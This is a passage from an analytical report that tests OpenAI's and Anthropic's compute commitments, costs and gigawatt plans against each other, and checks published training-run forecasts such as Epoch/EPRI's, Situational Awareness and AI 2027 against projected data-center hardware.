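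OpenAI has contracts with Oracle for 6 GW, according to 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. It also leases an Ohio campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, which is 8 GW according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, and 10 GW according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The 8 GW could be IT power and the 10 GW facility power, since a ratio of 1.25 is typical of a data center. With Amazon's 2 GW, these sites total 16 to 18 GW.

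All the deals add up to 42 to 44 GW, about 1.4 times OpenAI's plan, but this total can count the same capacity twice. In Ohio, for example, Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the first 4.25 GW. If Nvidia's chips fill that capacity, the same gigawatts are counted in both a chip deal and a site deal.

Counted separately, the chip deals nearly cover the 30 GW, but the sites fall 12 to 14 GW short. Some of the missing capacity will come from Microsoft, where OpenAI has committed to spend another $250 billion. At $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year, that pays for 3.4 GW for five years.

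The chip deals are also less firm than their size suggests. Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI shrank to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Broadcom plans to deploy only 1.3 GW of OpenAI's chip in fiscal 2027. To meet the original goal of 10 GW by the end of 2029, it would have to average about 4 GW a year after that.

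### Anthropic's $900 billion

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $517 billion to $901 billion, mainly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. The latest total, from its amended filing of November 10, is $900.9 billion through 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

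Some of the smaller totals have misleading dates or scope. Forlini dates a $417 billion group of commitments to December 31, 2025. But Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) gives $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started at that date, so Anthropic must have signed most of the $417 billion later. The filing's categories also overlap and can't simply be added, according to the same article.

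Parekh (2026), an October newsletter in *AI*, gives Anthropic's capacity as 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028, which is growth of 2.2 times a year on average. If capacity then stayed at 15 GW, Anthropic would use 50 gigawatt-years between October 2026 and the end of 2030. The $451.6 billion would cover $9.0 billion per gigawatt-year, slightly less than the $10 billion Anthropic was paying in the second quarter of 2026, when its fleet was about 2.2 GW on this path.

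The final bill will probably be higher. Anthropic leases buildings early and commits to the chips later, so some of these leases cover no computing hardware. Its table of commitments also leaves out the $125–150 billion it expects to pay for TPU capacity delivered from 2028 to 2031. Adding three-quarters of that amount would raise the rent to about $11 billion per gigawatt-year, which is still in line with owners' costs.

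The commitments after 2030 appear to cover mostly buildings and power, with few chips. They total about $449 billion, which over 15 years is $30 billion a year, or $2 billion per gigawatt for 15 GW. That matches the annual cost of a building and its power equipment. Some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom run for five.

Individual deals produce very different prices:

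- **Amazon.** Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036, and the agreement covers up to 5 GW. At $9 billion per gigawatt-year, the money pays for 5 GW for less than two and a half years. The two figures are compatible only if $110 billion is a minimum and the full 5 GW would cost far more.
- **Google and Broadcom.** GIC, an investor in Anthropic, lists 5 GW of TPU capacity from the two companies. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives 3.5 GW from Broadcom for 2027 to 2031, which may be part of the same 5 GW. Almazora reports $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to Broadcom. If a gigawatt costs $35 billion, as in Broadcom's first financing for Anthropic, a five-year lease has to bring in about $42 billion. The leases would then cover 3.8 GW, close to 3.5.
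- **SpaceX.** Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a contract at $1.25 billion a month for 300 MW and more than 220,000 GPUs. That is $50 billion per gigawatt-year, over three times what OpenAI paid in 2025. Epoch AI describes the deal as including part of a second site, so the true price is somewhat lower.

The SpaceX price explains much of Anthropic's recent swing from profit to loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. A forecast that applied the SpaceX price to 15 GW would overstate Anthropic's costs several times over.

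Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX have grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Either company can cancel them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic can't cancel its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on similar terms, and it owes them minimums totaling $276 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity.

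The $70.7 billion due in the next year is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter, so Anthropic can afford the bill if growth slows but doesn't stop. It will need further growth to meet its commitments for later years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts.

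### How much of the world's computing would they need?

The largest AI labs used less of the world's computing in 2025 than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of the year:

| Lab | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
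| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five labs together had 6.1 million H100e. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that, if chips take a quarter to install, about 16 million were running worldwide, which makes the labs' share 38%. If chips take two quarters, 12 million were running and the share was about half. Much of the rest was used to rank advertisements and posts, serve cloud customers or run smaller companies' models.

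OpenAI and Anthropic's plans would take their combined compute from 3.3 GW at the end of 2025 to 21.5 GW at the end of 2027. Based on the chip sales and suppliers' plans in earlier sections, the AI equipment running worldwide would grow from about 18 GW of IT power to 60–65 GW over the same period. The two companies would take about 40% of the capacity added in those two years, and their share of the world's running capacity would rise from about 18% to a third.

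That is a large share, but chip supply doesn't rule it out. The two companies can also take over chips that others already use, as Anthropic did when it rented SpaceX's first Colossus site. The strain on chip supply is greatest in 2026, when their plans call for nearly half of the new capacity. Epoch thinks the two companies are the most likely cause of this year's rise in GPU rental prices.

The plans become easier to supply after 2027 if chip makers reach their targets. OpenAI would need another 18 GW by 2030 and Anthropic at least 5.5 GW. Together, that would be about a quarter of three years' chip output if annual sales stayed at their expected 2027 level. But the plans conflict with the IEA's projection for 2030, which implies about 92 GW of AI equipment worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic would need 45 GW of that, leaving about half for Google, Meta, China and every other user.

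### Verdicts

| Plan or estimate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 1.9 GW and $16.3 billion in 2025 | Holds | The two estimates of its fleet differ by 6% |
| Anthropic: 1.4 GW and $7.3 billion in 2025 | Holds | Late growth and cheaper chips cut the gap to 1.3–1.4× |
| OpenAI: 30 GW for $1.4 trillion | Holds on one reading | Fits the construction cost; too low as eight years of rent |
| OpenAI: 30 GW by 2030 for $600 billion | Holds on one reading | Only if most of the capacity arrives late |
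| OpenAI: 30 GW by 2030 for $750–856 billion | Holds | Rents stay level or fall by up to 30% |
| OpenAI: chip and site deals added together | Fails | They count the same gigawatts twice |
| Anthropic: 15 GW by 2028, $452 billion by 2030 | Holds | About $9 billion per gigawatt-year, before some chips |
| Anthropic: up to 5 GW from Amazon for $110 billion | Holds on one reading | Only if $110 billion is a minimum |
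| Both labs' capacity in 2027 | Holds | Needs about 40% of the world's new AI capacity for two years |

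## Do the projected training runs fit the projected hardware?

Through 2027, the largest training runs that forecasters expect mostly fit inside the data centers companies are building. After that, training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year unless AI labs link several sites or give single runs a much larger share of their chips.

### From chips to FLOP

For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 35% of peak, the training formula (accelerators × peak speed × fraction of peak × seconds) gives

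100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 = 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A real run of this size supports the 35% figure. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared, xAI used roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s, possibly for around 120 days. Those figures imply that the chips averaged 39% of their peak performance, within the 30–40% that the paper gives as typical of large runs.

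A chip runs at peak speed only when all its arithmetic units are busy. The units often wait for data from memory or other chips, and larger clusters can make the waiting worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores, reaches an even smaller share of peak speed because the model has to generate its answers before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% of peak for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%. At 10%, 90 days of reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s adds only 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of what pretraining would add in the same time.

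### How large are the runs now?

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI in mid-2026. Labs disclose little, so larger runs may well exist. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but calls the figure speculative and gives a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for leading language models at 5x a year since 2020. It also puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year and in chip performance per dollar at 1.49x a year. Multiplying the last two gives 5.2x, so the three rates are consistent.

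If the record for training compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would pass 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026. The hardware for such a run exists. Colossus 2, the newer of the two SpaceX campuses near Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100e. Running at 35% of peak for 90 days, it could perform 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit numbers, or about half that in 16-bit.

### Do the site records agree with each other?

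Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year, and that the IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that computing per watt improves by a factor of 1.43 a year.

That rate is believable. Epoch AI's figure for energy efficiency gains in leading AI chips is about 40% a year, and a wider set of GPUs improved by 26% a year. The two Colossus campuses imply a similar gain of about 31% a year. The first had 100,000 H100e on 139 MW in September 2024, or 1,390 watts each, and Colossus 2 needs about 860 watts each. All of these rates are rough, since the compute trend rests on only ten records and the power trend on six, and some sites set more than one record.

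Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 agree less well. *Trends in AI* gives it 1.5 million H100e, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives it 946 MW of IT power. At the GB300's 1.14 million H100e per gigawatt, that much power supports 1.1 million H100e. Reaching 1.5 million would take 1.3 GW, or a mix of GPUs that included about 90,000 Rubins, which Nvidia only began shipping in the quarter to October. The larger figure may include equipment that is still being installed.

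### Can everything keep growing at once?

If training runs achieve a constant fraction of peak performance and each record run uses all of the largest site, training compute grows as fast as site capacity multiplied by run length. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Multiplying this by site capacity's growth factor of 3.3 a year gives 4.6, which is within Epoch's range of 4 to 6 for training compute.

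Longer runs will be the first source of growth in training compute to end. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who starts later, with better ones, can overtake a very long run. Epoch estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months and expects training runs for leading models to reach that length around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

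Epoch also expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The developer QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Going from 1.1 million to 3.5 million in 16 months means growing 2.3 times a year. Even if training runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, single-site training compute would grow only 3.2 times a year over that period.

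Developers can speed up training by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, a one-time change that can nearly double the compute. They can also link campuses, as Google DeepMind did when it trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas.

Power falls further behind its trend than computing does. The three sites that Epoch expects to set power records in 2028 have 1.7 to 2.3 GW of IT power, about half what the trend predicts. Better chips make up part of the difference. Hyperion's estimated 3.7 million H100e on 1.68 GW is 2.2 million per gigawatt, close to the 2.46 million for Rubin GPUs. Its computing and power estimates are therefore consistent if it runs mostly on chips of that generation.

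In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100e. The Cedar Rapids campus would be large enough, but only from mid-November 2027. The projection holds if the run spans several sites or if it starts at Cedar Rapids around that date. If it starts there, the model would appear in 2028.

### Epoch and EPRI's 4 to 16 gigawatts

*Scaling Intelligence* projects that the largest training run will draw 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, counting cooling. It starts from this relationship:

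growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

With compute growing 4.2 times a year, runs lengthening by 10–20% and efficiency improving by 33–52%, estimated power growth is 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with a central value of 2.6.

The published range depends on the starting point and the end date. The main text gives a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, which grows to 5–21 GW in five years. The appendix puts the trend at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, which grows to 4.1–16.4 GW over the same period and matches the headline range. "By 2030" therefore means the start of 2030, and one more year of growth would bring the range to 9–48 GW.

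The central case also fits the compute trend. It implies 9.5 GW of facility power, or 7.3 GW of IT power, at the start of 2030. If chips by then do 1.6 times as much work per watt as Rubin, that power could run 28 million H100e. Running at 35% of peak for 200 days, the run length the authors expect by 2030, those chips would perform 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Extending the trend from Grok 3 at 4.2 times a year gives 5.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The gap ratio of 1.5 is within the uncertainty of the inputs.

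Companies' building plans support the lower half of the range. The largest site planned for May 2028 has 2.3 GW of IT power, or about 2.9 GW with cooling. If the power of the largest site grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the rate Epoch AI finds in its projected sites, a single campus would reach 5.7 GW by the start of 2030. A 16 GW run would almost certainly need several linked campuses.

A training run at the high end of the projection would also need an unusual share of one company's chips. OpenAI's plans imply 17 to 22 GW of IT power at the start of 2030. In a fleet with 20 GW of IT power, a 200-day run would use 8% of a year's capacity at 4 GW of facility power and 34% at 16 GW. OpenAI's final training runs made up about 7% of its cloud spending in 2024, so the low end fits the way labs use their chips now, but the high end would require them to concentrate much more of their capacity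 on one model.

In March 2025 Anthropic predicted that leading runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027. The company expects to have 9.5 GW in total that year, so such a run would occupy 40–50% of its capacity. That is possible for a few months, but it is a much larger share than labs have recently given to one run.

### Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts very rapid progress toward AI that outperforms people and includes a table of the largest training clusters to 2030. The last two columns below come from dividing his totals.

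| Year | H100e | Cost | Power | Watts per H100e | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 1,000 | Tens of thousands |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | 1,000 | Tens of thousands |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 1,000 | Tens of thousands |
| 2030 | 100 million | More than $1 trillion | 100 GW | 1,000 | More than $10,000 |

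Aschenbrenner's power column uses 1,000 watts per H100e in every row, so it allows for no improvement in chips' power efficiency. That figure was too low for the early clusters. *Scaling Intelligence* puts the cluster that trained GPT-4 at 22 MW, and the first Colossus campus at around 150 MW when it had 100,000 H100s, or about 1,500 watts each.

The 2026 row, written two years ahead, matches Colossus 2 almost exactly. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100e and 0.95 GW of IT power, and would cost about $45 billion at roughly $47 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

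The fixed 1,000 watts per H100e is too high by 2028. With Rubin GPUs, 10 million H100e would need 4.1 GW of IT power, or about 5.3 GW with cooling, which is roughly half of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW. Epoch's compute trend reaches 10 million H100e at one site around July 2028, but Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin are due to have only about 5 million each when complete. A cluster of 10 million H100e in 2028 would have to combine sites.

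The 2030 row is inconsistent if "more than $1 trillion" means close to $1 trillion. Spread over 100 GW, $1 trillion is $10 billion per gigawatt, but the building and its power supply cost $13 billion per gigawatt even without servers. Filling 100 GW with AI equipment would cost about $4 trillion.

If computing per watt improves by a factor of 1.26 a year for three years after Rubin, the row's chip count and cost for Aschenbrenner's cluster are consistent with each other, but its power is overstated by a factor of almost four. The cluster's 100 million H100e would need 20 GW of IT power, or 26 GW of facility power, which would cost $1.06 trillion at $40 billion per gigawatt. That would still be equal to two-thirds of the 30 GW that OpenAI plans to have for all its work in 2030.

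### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research. In late 2025 OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW of power, and has spent $100 billion.

The scenario's spending and power work out to $50 billion per gigawatt, which is about right for IT power. Its implied 800 watts per H100e is close to the 826 watts of IT power for a fleet made up entirely of GB200s, but no lab had such a fleet in 2025. OpenAI ended the year with 1.95 GW and 1.74 million H100e, or 1,120 watts per H100e, because much of its fleet was older. The scenario was therefore almost exactly right about the leading lab's power but overestimated its computing capacity by a factor of 1.4.

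The scenario's training runs were further ahead of actual events. OpenBrain's latest public model in late 2025 took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, twice the largest known run. Its new data centers will let it train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. That run would occupy all 2.5 million H100e for about 67 days at 35% of 8-bit peak, or 18% of the fleet's capacity for a year. The fleet at least doubles during 2026 in the scenario, which lowers the share to 9% or less, close to OpenAI's 7%.

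A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that the world's stock of AI computing will grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Each leading company would then have 15–20% of the stock.

On that path, the world would have had 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that chip makers had sold 20.2 million by then, of which about 16 million were running. OpenAI had 11% of the running chips, while OpenBrain's 2.5 million would be 14% of the projected stock.

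The rest of the forecast can be tested against the chip estimates in earlier sections. Operators will probably switch on about 15 GW of AI equipment in 2026 and 27 to 32 GW in 2027. Each new gigawatt would supply 1.2 million H100e in 2026 and 1.8 million in 2027, when roughly half the new power might go to Rubin. That would bring the stock to 83 to 92 million H100e by the end of 2027. Dean's 100 million is at most 1.2 times this estimate.

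OpenAI's plan for about 12 GW by then would give it around 17.5 million H100e, or 19–21% of the total, slightly above Dean's range. The chip stock, its power and the leader's share are therefore consistent with each other and with company plans. The 2027 figures still depend on chip makers and builders meeting those plans.

### Why training can slow while building continues

Final training runs use a small part of a lab's computing. Denain and Wu estimate that they accounted for 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they accounted for 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs' share of operations is likely higher than their share of spending, because experiments probably use chips less efficiently.

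Labs have good reason to spend this way. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has argued that a lab should be sure of its methods before it commits to an expensive run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Labs also need computing to serve users, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving its products and research and development.

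A company's largest training run can shrink while its total computing capacity grows. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's research compute budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. That budget grew 1.8 times, while total cloud spending grew 2.4 times. If each dollar had bought 49% more computing and final runs had kept a constant share of the research budget, those runs would have grown 2.7 times, about half the long-run trend.

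OpenAI's plans imply that growth in its training compute will very likely slow before 2030. If it has 12 GW in 2027 and 30 GW in 2030, and its chips do 1.26 times as much work per watt each year, its computing capacity grows about fivefold over those three years. If training compute kept growing 5 times a year, it would grow 125-fold over the same period. Final training runs would then need 25 times their current 7% share of the fleet, or 175% of it.
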